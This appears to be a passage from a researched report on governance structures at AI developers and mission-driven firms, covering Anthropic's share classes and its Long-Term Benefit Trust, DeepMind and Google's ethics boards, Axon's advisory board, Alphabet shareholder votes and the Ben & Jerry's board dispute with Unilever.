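loops worked out by elimination that the trust had elected Liddell, since the company's announcement did not say so.

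### Five classes of share

Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. With one vote per share, he and the other founders could have lost control of ordinary shareholder votes to new investors. The company therefore created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

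Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus of 26 October, sets out each class's powers. The final prospectus in November kept the same division.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
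| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The "general vote" covers matters put to all shareholders, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The trust has no part in this vote. The 50.1% and the four board seats are therefore separate powers, and neither can directly outvote the other.

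Some of the largest investors have no say in either. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the sale and Google 13.4%, all in Class N. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering. These investors have other ways to apply pressure. Most sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity under contracts that govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to influence the company, but the OpenAI case showed how much a supplier of computing power can matter to a board it has no vote on.

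### How many directors can the public elect?

Class A shareholders cannot elect any directors against the founders' wishes. If the founders back one candidate for a general seat and every Class A shareholder backs another, the founders' candidate wins by 50.1% to 49.9%. The same happens in all three general-seat elections, and Class A shareholders have no vote on the other four seats.

In practice the gap would be wider, because many small shareholders don't vote. If the owners of half the Class A shares voted, the founders would cast about two-thirds of all the votes. The founders also own some Class A shares. Popular AI notes that selling more stock to the public would make no difference, because the single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many Class A shares exist.

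Outsiders have a chance of winning a seat only if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote. The founders' votes are then generally split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. If 60% of the Class A votes went to one candidate, 60% of the founders' votes would too, and the candidate would win. Shareholders could fill three seats this way, one fewer than the trust.

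The founders' share will disappear once most of them are no longer involved, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The board will then become staggered, with three groups of similar size serving three-year terms. Companies once used this arrangement to hold off hostile takeovers, because a buyer needs more than one annual meeting to replace most of the directors. Ordinary shareholders would then control the general vote, but the trust would keep its four seats. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic until that point, after which the trust will run it.

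The listing did make it easier for outsiders to sue over how the board balances profit and mission. To sue while the company was unlisted, shareholders would have needed 2% of its stock, or about $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported. The threshold for a listed company is $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83.

### The fourth seat

The trust has less control over one of its four seats, which belongs to a "designated" director. If the trustees choose someone for that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote, 凤凰网 reports. Zinner confirms from the final prospectus that one of the four seats needs this extra approval.

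Four is the smallest majority on a board of seven. The trust can fill three seats by itself and the founders can fill three, so the designated director would have the deciding vote in a dispute between the two sides.

Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can choose most of the board. KSL explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust has the power to elect directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to give a founder a part in contesting one of the trust's choices.

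If the trustees believed that the chief executive was hiding a serious danger, they couldn't dismiss him themselves. Four directors would have to vote for it, and if the founders' three directors were opposed, all four of the trust's directors would have to agree. The trustees could freely replace three of those four if they were reluctant. But if the designated director were reluctant and had given no cause for removal, the employees might end up deciding.

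OpenAI had no such procedure in November 2023, when its staff prevailed over the directors by threatening to leave. A formal vote would at least give trustees a chance to present their evidence before anyone resigned. The result might still be the same, since employees who own stock have money at stake and many may feel loyal to the founders. Class E shares carry no right to profits, unlike the employee shares with extra votes at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, but employees would still have a financial interest in any other stock they own.

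### Who can change or end the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to alter the original arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and argued that an experimental body needed one because few people get such a design right the first time.

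The required supermajority rose as the trust gained power. It was 75% of the voting power until November 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that checked the figure against the company's charter. This excluded the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. The charter also allowed separate majorities of the founders' and investors' stock as an alternative. The wiki gives a threshold of 85% from November 2025, a year after the trust's final phase-in. Stockholders with just over 15% of the relevant votes could then save the trust.

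By the autumn of 2026, it was harder to establish whether other shareholders could override the trust. After Anthropic amended its charter in September, loops read it and found no clause that let them do so. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of other classes. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

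Mowshowitz concludes that, since the listing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The original failsafe protected investors against the trustees, and Fortune (2026) reported that the law professors Fried and Reiter saw the investors' power to end the trust as an advantage over OpenAI's structure. Outside investors now cannot win a general vote against the founders, and the largest of them hold non-voting shares, so the people with the best chance of overruling the trust work at the company it is supposed to check.

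Employees could help the founders remove inconvenient trustees, but if the founders need their help, the employees could also protect the trust by refusing. Employees who joined Anthropic for its mission might refuse, though they might not if they have just become rich from its shares.

The filing also covers the possibility that Class T passes to someone who does not share the trust's purpose. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But, as at any other public benefit corporation, no body charged with protecting the mission would appoint or dismiss them.

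### What the trust has done with its power

Most of what is publicly known about the trust's work is its appointments. It has elected Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan to the board, and it has replaced four of its own five original members. Anthropic says the trust has also advised the board and executives on how to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. This advice may matter a good deal, but outsiders cannot judge it because it is given in private.

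Two of the trust's appointees, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has relevant experience, having overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. It is less clear what the committee could do about a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, who has the final say over a powerful but risky release. Frazier had not seen an explicit rule that management must defer to the board.

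OpenAI's safety committee has an express power to halt a release, though most members of the board it belongs to also serve the company. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the business but have no comparable power. To stop a launch, they would have to work through directors, and the fastest route would be for those directors to call a board meeting and instruct the chief executive.

The trust had even less leverage in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board, so they could not have blocked the change without a tie or the support of at least one other director. The trustees had no vote of their own on the policy, so any influence they had must have come through advice or the directors they had already chosen.

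Anthropic has not gone back to its earlier position. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will slow development of the most advanced models only if the rest of the industry does the same. This is a reasonable position, because a pause by one developer might let a less careful one take the lead. But it also makes the trustees' task harder, since they can no longer hold executives to a public promise to stop.

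### Critics and defenders

The most common complaint is about who chose the trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five, those five picked others, and the public has never had a vote. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in selecting the first trustees might help preserve the mission but also raised questions about the trust's independence.

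Anthropic responds that the trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity. This addresses one kind of conflict of interest, but it does not show that the trustees would challenge founders whose judgment they respect. A body that selects its own members can also keep choosing people who think alike. Public elections would have problems too, including campaigns by companies with money at stake. Anthropic has not adopted any of the options between election and self-selection, such as letting outside institutions nominate some of the trustees.

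The rules governing the trust were still undisclosed on 22 October 2026, four days before the share filing, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. The article reported that the trust could block important company decisions, which readers could not check. Two weeks earlier, loops had asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust in its choice of directors.

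Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust was an experiment and that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". The phased growth of the trust's power was consistent with that modest claim. But for three years, outsiders could not see the terms of the experiment, including the rules for ending it. Anthropic disclosed much more in its share filing because it wanted to sell stock.

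Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's share filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He describes self-improving AI as the core of the business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic has long argued in its defence that effective safety research requires the most advanced models, that these are very expensive, and that a company without commercial success cannot push its competitors towards better practices.

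The trustees are supposed to judge whether that defence still holds as the risks grow. They have little reason to slow the company down while they accept it. To act on a decision to reject it, they will need four directors who agree with them, including one whose appointment or removal the employees may have to decide.

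## Google and DeepMind: ethics panels, a failed plan for independent directors, and shareholder votes

Anthropic's founders gave a trust the right to elect directors while they still controlled the company. DeepMind's founders sold their London AI laboratory to Google in 2014, then spent years trying to negotiate something comparable. Meanwhile, Google and DeepMind set up several ethics advisory bodies, none of which had a seat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's shareholders also asked it to nominate directors who would bring in the views of staff or expertise in human rights.

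### The ethics board promised in 2014

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. When Google bought DeepMind, it agreed to set up an ethics board to ensure that the technology was not abused, according to two people familiar with the deal cited in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014).

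*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's article in The Economist's sister magazine 1843, gave the fullest public account of that promise five years later. A person familiar with the sale told him that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers. It gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, and prevented Google from taking it over on its own. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. The companies never published the members' names, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

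If this account is right, the Ethics Board had a stronger legal position than an ordinary advisory panel because a contract gave it control of an asset, but that asset, AGI, did not exist yet. Suleyman said in 2017 that the board concentrated on AGI, which he thought was 10 to 30 years away, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. The products that DeepMind was already building for hospitals and for Google therefore fell largely outside the board's work. Google and DeepMind might well also have disagreed about when a system had become general enough for the agreement to apply.

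Secrecy made the promise hard to enforce. Employees, journalists and the public could not complain that Google had ignored the Ethics Board if they did not know who was on it or what it had decided. Three of its members were also executives of DeepMind, the laboratory it was supposed to govern. The board offered DeepMind's founders clearer protection against Google than it offered anyone else against DeepMind.

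### A board divided three ways

Beyond a contract, DeepMind's founders soon wanted a new board split among Google representatives, DeepMind representatives and independent members, and a separate legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. They feared that a single corporation would otherwise control very powerful AI, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), which retells a Wall Street Journal report.

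If Google, DeepMind and the independents had held equal numbers of seats, neither Google nor DeepMind could have won a vote without help from another group. The independents would have decided any dispute between Google, which paid for the research, and DeepMind, which carried it out. This would have been a bigger change than adding one ethicist to Alphabet's board, where an outsider could be outvoted every time. It would also have made the choice of independents the most important term of the deal, since either side could have won control by filling those seats with its allies.

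Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, reports that he and Suleyman persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards taking DeepMind out of Google. Lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let DeepMind leave.

Hoffman's pledge of a billion dollars would not have funded DeepMind for long. By Hodson's figures, DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, even though it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million. At the exchange rate of the time, the pledge would have covered less than three years of such losses, and the cost of training AI systems was rising. An independent DeepMind would have needed either another rich backer, with demands of its own, or a continuing subsidy from Google.

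Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to CSET, a Georgetown research centre. Fudzilla plausibly infers that Google wanted to control a technology that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called key to the company's future. Google owned DeepMind outright, so it could refuse without persuading a court, a regulator or another shareholder. Instead, it arranged for a board of mostly senior Google executives to review DeepMind's work.

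DeepMind's founders had some bargaining power. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and Google had good reason to fear losing them to Facebook or Apple. At OpenAI, the same kind of loyalty defeated a board that had full legal authority. At DeepMind, it probably helped the founders keep some independence from Google for several years, but it did not get them a new governance structure.

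DeepMind has since become less separate from Google. In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was stepping down as DeepMind's chief executive. Two people familiar with his thinking said Google had not forced him out (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*). Google said he would focus on science and long-term strategy. But it did not name a new chief executive for DeepMind, and three of its engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was moving to Google's headquarters in California.

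Later that month Google decided to move a team of about 90 people who work on responsible AI from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying. Some staff worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify dangers in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). As DeepMind's owner, Google could make changes like these without a vote. With a three-way board, it would probably have had to win the independent directors' support.

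### The DeepMind Health reviewers

DeepMind's most open experiment was part of its work with British hospitals. In 2016 it set up a health division, whose main product, an app called Streams, alerted doctors to patients with acute kidney injury. The app needed confidential medical records, and many people disliked a Google subsidiary handling them, so DeepMind appointed nine unpaid or lightly involved outsiders to examine the division's work.

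Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, wrote that the company had looked for experts who "could be angry and critical". The members listed in the panel's first annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017) included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Mike Bracken, who had led the British government's digital service. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the panel.

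The reviewers had no vote but were unusually free to speak. Huppert recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies* that they signed no confidentiality agreements and could see anything at DeepMind Health except patients' data. They chose their own subjects and had a budget to commission research. Their only real obligation was to publish an annual report, and the company had no say in its contents. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies that handle sensitive data to follow the example.

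The panel used this freedom in its first year to hire a security firm, which examined everything from the app's code to the locks on the data centre. It published the firm's report in full, including a few minor failings. Huppert asked Microsoft's health business whether it would accept a similar audit, and the business replied that it didn't need one because it knew its software was secure.

The panel also took its own legal advice on whether DeepMind had exceeded its rights over data from the Royal Free, a London hospital group. DeepMind paid for the advice, but Huppert doubts that the company knew which lawyers the panel had chosen until afterwards. The lawyers concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law. By Huppert's account, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, later agreed about DeepMind but found serious failings at the hospital. The panel's second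 annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018) linked to the Streams agreements with four hospital groups so that readers could check the terms.

In that report, the panel also questioned how the division intended to make money. It had seen no sign that the company planned to sell patient data or use it for advertising, but it urged the company to be clearer, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’*. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, welcomed the reviewers' "robust challenges". Five months later, Google announced it was absorbing the health division.

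Hodson found from documents released under freedom of information law that DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind answered that no contract would move without the hospital's consent. The review panel also closed. The company explained that the panel had overseen a British entity that was now joining a global one (BIIA, *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*).

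The reviewers and DeepMind had disagreed more than their public exchanges suggested. According to Techzine, the Wall Street Journal reported disputes over the reviewers' access to information, whether their recommendations should bind the company, and how independent DeepMind was from Google. Bracken had already resigned in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that Bracken had asked Suleyman to give the reviewers the powers of non-executive directors, and that Suleyman had scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Huppert defended the original design, arguing that reviewers who owed no duty of confidentiality could do something that directors could not.

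Huppert calls the result "a mixed bag". He credits the panel with improving how the division gathered clinical evidence and involved patients, but he admits that it did not persuade the public to trust DeepMind. He also says that because the reviewers had signed no confidentiality agreements and were free to publish everything, Alphabet would not tell them about matters outside DeepMind Health that it wanted to keep secret. This kept them away from the level of the company where executives could decide to dissolve the division.

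### Google's council of 2019

In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would discuss the ethics of its AI work. The members included the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti and the former diplomat William Burns. The council was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions, but it had no power to stop a product.

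Two other appointments were immediately controversial. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company. Google's staff had protested the year before against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James, citing her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Acquisti resigned. Google cancelled the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met.

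A defender of the council could say that an advisory group for a company with billions of users ought to include conservatives, and that staff had vetoed a view they disliked. The petitioners argued that James's positions threatened people whom AI systems were already likely to harm. Neither argument settles who should have chosen the members. Google had picked all eight, and no outside group had chosen any of them. If a professional body, a union or a legislature had nominated James, opponents could still have objected to her views, but Google could not have ended the dispute simply by withdrawing its invitation.

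The petition had more effect on Google than the council did. The employees had no formal role in the decision either, but Google needed their work.

### Axon's advisers resign

Axon, an American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, kept its AI ethics board for much longer. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes how the board worked. It had eleven members and held two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between. Each member received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, up to $15,000 in total. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, supplied staff, and the board published two annual reports.

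In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. But in June 2022, shortly after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans for drones that would carry Tasers in schools. It had not consulted the board, which had recently voted against even a limited trial of Taser drones by police. Nine of the eleven members resigned publicly, and Axon paused the project within days.

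The advisers lost the argument inside the company but got at least a delay by resigning. Their resignations mattered because they had built a public record and because Axon sells to police departments and cities that answer to voters. But advisers can resign only once, and Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, which the first board had persuaded the company to shelve.

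### How to design an ethics board

Schuett and two colleagues use such cases to set out the choices an AI company faces. Two of the three worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the third at Stanford University. They use "ethics board" to mean any collective body intended to promote ethical behaviour, separate from the board of directors. The table lists their five main questions, with an example of why each matters.

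| Question | Main options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What is the board responsible for? | Advising directors, reviewing releases and risks, interpreting ethical principles, hearing from whistleblowers | DeepMind's health reviewers could investigate any part of the division but not Alphabet |
| What is its legal structure? | A separate body with a contract, or a group inside the company | DeepMind's health panel closed when Google reorganised the division |
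| Who sits on it? | People chosen by the directors, by a special committee or by existing members | Two of Google's choices helped to end its 2019 council |
| How does it decide, and do its decisions bind? | Various voting rules; advice or contractual force | Axon could announce its drones without asking |
| What resources does it have? | Money, information and outside experts | DeepMind's health reviewers could pay for a security audit |

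Whether an ethics board can bind a company depends on the board's legal structure. A board made up of the company's employees can learn a great deal from colleagues, but managers can dissolve it and its members may fear for their careers. A board set up as a separate organisation can sign a contract that obliges the company to follow its decisions, though the company can still disobey and accept the legal consequences. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to such a contract. The only binding ethics board they found was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram.

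Procedural rules can matter as much as formal power. A board that needs a very large majority to act will tend to do nothing, and its members cannot respond to an emergency if only the company can call a meeting. The paper recommends that a company should not be able to remove members over the substance of their decisions. It also favors funding the board indirectly, because a company that pays its critics each year can threaten to stop.

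Schuett and colleagues see an ethics board as only an extra layer of defence, which mostly repeats or supports work others in the company should already be doing. It might even do harm if staff who assess risks become careless because they assume the board will catch their mistakes.

One of their ideas for further research is to connect an ethics board to real corporate power by letting it appoint one or more of the company's directors. A special share class of the kind described earlier could carry that right. An outside ethics body could then publish criticism while its director saw the company's confidential papers.

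### What Alphabet's shareholders asked for

Investors have tried to influence Alphabet's board more directly, through shareholder proposals. US rules allow shareholders of a listed company to put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting, but most are only requests, which the directors may ignore even if they pass.

A 2019 shareholder proposal called for Alphabet to nominate an employee representative as a director, and a 2022 proposal called for a policy on having non-management employees as directors. Shareholders voted in 2020 and 2021 on whether the board should nominate an independent candidate with recognised expertise in human or civil rights. Another 2021 proposal would have turned Alphabet into a public benefit corporation. Alphabet's board recommended voting against all of these proposals, and none passed.

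The shareholder proposals were certain to fail because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held about 51% of all votes in those years and could block any proposal they opposed. They own most of Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one and Class C shares carry none.

The published percentages therefore understate support among other investors. Suppose the founders hold 51 of a company's 100 votes, everyone votes, and the founders oppose a proposal. If the proposal receives 10% of the total, those 10 votes came from the other 49, so about 20% of the other votes were in favour. If it receives 25%, just over half of them were. If some of the smaller shareholders don't vote, the same percentage means even higher support among those who do.

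A separate proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won roughly 30% in several of those years, or about 60% of the votes outside the founders' control. The proposals for new kinds of director fell well short of the roughly 25% needed for a majority of those outside votes. Most of Alphabet's other investors wanted more power for themselves but did not want to give a board seat to an employee or a human-rights specialist. The founders' votes guaranteed that the director proposals would fail, but the proposals would also have failed without them.

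The human-rights proposals were also weaker than they sound, because Alphabet's directors would have selected the candidate and the founders' votes would have decided the election. A director chosen this way might have known a great deal about surveillance or censorship but would have depended on the company's existing leaders for the seat.

Investors in AI developers have even fewer options. OpenAI is not listed, so its investors cannot use this route. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so the balance of votes there is almost the same as at Alphabet.

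### Would one vote do more than none?

In the request to Suleyman, Bracken assumed that a director can do more than an adviser, which is clearly true in some respects. Huppert's panel could learn nothing about Alphabet's secret plans, and Axon's advisers heard about the drones too late. A director has a right to see the company's papers, and so would have had a better chance of objecting before the company committed itself, when changing course is easiest.

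A seat on DeepMind's board would not have protected Bracken from dismissal. Alphabet, Google's parent, owned all of DeepMind, and British law lets a company's sole shareholder remove a director by a simple vote. An independent director who opposed the transfer of the health division could also have been outvoted. An ethicist would have needed a seat on Alphabet's board to have any say over Google's own plans, and might still have lost ten to one on a board of eleven.

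Directors must keep the company's secrets, so an ethicist on the board could not do as the health reviewers did and publish a security audit without permission. At Alphabet, an ordinary Delaware corporation, they would also owe a duty to shareholders. A director can still publicly oppose a policy that is already public, as Leon Sullivan did at General Motors over its business in South Africa. But the effect of such opposition depends on the director's reputation, much as it did for Axon's advisers, and very little on their board vote.

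A further objection to ethicists in particular is that their expertise does not tell them whose interests to put first as directors, and they disagree with one another about most of the questions an AI company faces. An employee director can ask the employees what they think, but an ethicist has no electorate to consult or answer to. A company that chooses its own ethicist can also choose one whose views it finds convenient. The best reply is that boards contain many people who understand finance and few who are trained to notice harm to outsiders. A good question at the right moment may change a decision without a vote, though this advantage is almost impossible to measure from outside because boards rarely publish their arguments.

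Judging by these cases, a single board vote adds less than its supporters hope. The health reviewers used their budget and their right to publish to obtain a public audit, and Axon's advisers obtained a pause by resigning together. The advisers lacked early information and protection from a company that could ignore or disband them. A board seat would provide the information, but it would provide the protection only if someone other than the company's owner had the right to appoint and remove its holder.

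## Ben & Jerry's: independent directors against an owner

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's gave its outside directors the protection that Google's advisers lacked. The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and accepted a board most of whose members it could not choose or dismiss. The two sides kept their quarrels private for twenty years. Then the directors tried to end sales in territory that Israel controls, and by early 2026 every independent director had lost their seat or resigned.

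### What Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and sold shares to the public from 1984. By 1999 the share price had dropped nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 Unilever became the only shareholder. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses the merger documents to set out the terms of the sale.

The new "Independent Board" had eleven seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to "Class I" directors, who at first came from the old board and elected the members of their own class by majority vote. Although Unilever owned every share, a Class I director could be removed only at the request of a majority of the Class I directors.

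The documents divided authority by subject. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that most directors reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand, and it decided where the company's charitable donations went. Unilever kept everything else, including finance, operations and the right to appoint the chief executive after consulting one or two directors. All staff reported to the chief executive.

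The directors say they used their position in 2008 to save a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, which the chief executive wanted to close. They also backed ice cream flavours that supported progressive causes. At times they considered suing Unilever, but the public heard little about it.

### The dispute over sales in Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. He sold it in Israel and in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In about 2014, activists began pressing the board to stop sales beyond those borders. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit called the Oakland Institute, became the board's chair in 2018. In July 2020, the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements.

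Zinger carried on, apparently because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers based on location. Fried and Reiter read this to mean that Ben & Jerry's could leave the settlements only by leaving Israel altogether.

On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The directors had approved a statement that did not mention continued sales in Israel. The chief executive added a promise to "stay in Israel through a different arrangement" and published it on the company's website. The directors told NBC News that this was not their position and accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement.

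More than thirty US states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. Customers in Israel filed two class actions, and Zinger sued in the United States. Nelson Peltz, an investor known for pressing underperforming companies to change, urged Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott and joined Unilever's board in July 2022.

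By then Unilever had settled with Zinger. In June 2022 it gave him the rights to run the business in Israel and the disputed territory for as long as he liked, under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors sued Unilever the next month, arguing that it had given away part of a brand they were supposed to protect.

That case ended in a settlement in December 2022. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's reasonable consent. In 2023 it also agreed to spend $2 million a year, for at least ten years, on almonds from Palestinian farmers or on direct support for them. The two sides were soon in dispute again when Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose. In March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable.

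### How the independent directors lost their seats

The directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had withheld money due under the settlement and blocked the company's statements about Gaza, and later added that it had suppressed criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company.

Two of the directors' allies then left, starting with the chief executive, David Stever. The directors alleged that Unilever had ousted him for supporting the company's activism, while Unilever said he had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). After Stever left, Unilever cut off the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had received about $5 million a year from the company. Unilever said that the foundation's trustees had resisted basic oversight by its auditors.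 Greenfield then resigned in protest in September 2025, after 47 years.

In December 2025 Unilever completed the separation of its ice cream business into a new listed company, Magnum. Unilever kept a 19.9% stake, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum changed the bylaws to limit directors to nine years and counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two others without using the old removal rule. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining Class I directors resigned rather than sign. Six of the eight sitting members had left by late January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported, and the two who remained were linked to the owners.

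The former directors challenged the changes in court, calling them part of a campaign to "censor, intimidate and purge" the board. The defendants replied that they had followed the merger agreement and that the independent board lacked standing to bring many of the claims (BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026)).

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel largely accepted the argument about standing. He dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement gave neither the Class I directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still contest the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments for themselves.

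The ruling exposed a weakness in the original design. The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order if anyone broke its terms, but the judge read it as giving that right to the company, whose owner was the party most likely to break them.

Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*, lists experience in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech among their credentials. The company also announced plans to replace the foundation. Cohen said the new directors had been added improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). If the appointments stand, directors chosen under Magnum's ownership will elect their own successors, so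 a rule written to keep the owner out of board selection would protect the owner's choices.

In September Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal, accusing her of abusive behaviour, choosing friends over independent candidates as directors, and channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to the Oakland Institute. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reported that her lawyers called the counterclaims a campaign to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinian rights. She is separately suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. Neither side has proved its allegations at trial.

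### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter's paper is about the danger that mission-driven boards will do too much for the mission. Critics usually predict the opposite, that directors will neglect the mission because they need money from investors and work from employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen.

Fried and Reiter argue that a company can measure profit and pay directors for it, but cannot measure "benefit to humanity" in the same way and so cannot reward directors for pursuing it well. If investors also cannot dismiss the directors, nobody can correct them when they misjudge a situation or follow their own politics. Fried and Reiter call such people "agents without principals", and "mission guardians" when their job is to override investors for the sake of a social purpose.

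Harm to investors would not by itself show that guardians had failed, since a company appoints them to give up some profit. Fried and Reiter therefore ask whether the mission gained anything. They conclude that it was set back at Ben & Jerry's, where Zinger, whose licence was about to expire, gained permanent rights. They find the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the directors' attempt to dismiss Altman ended with him in charge and most of them off the board. They call harm to both investors and the mission "double trouble", and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

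They argue that the risk grows with time because guardians choose their successors and circumstances change. Nobody in 2000 expected a board of quiet business directors to become one that fought its owner over the Middle East. So although they doubt that OpenAI's current directors will repeat the events of 2023, they find little long-term reassurance in that.

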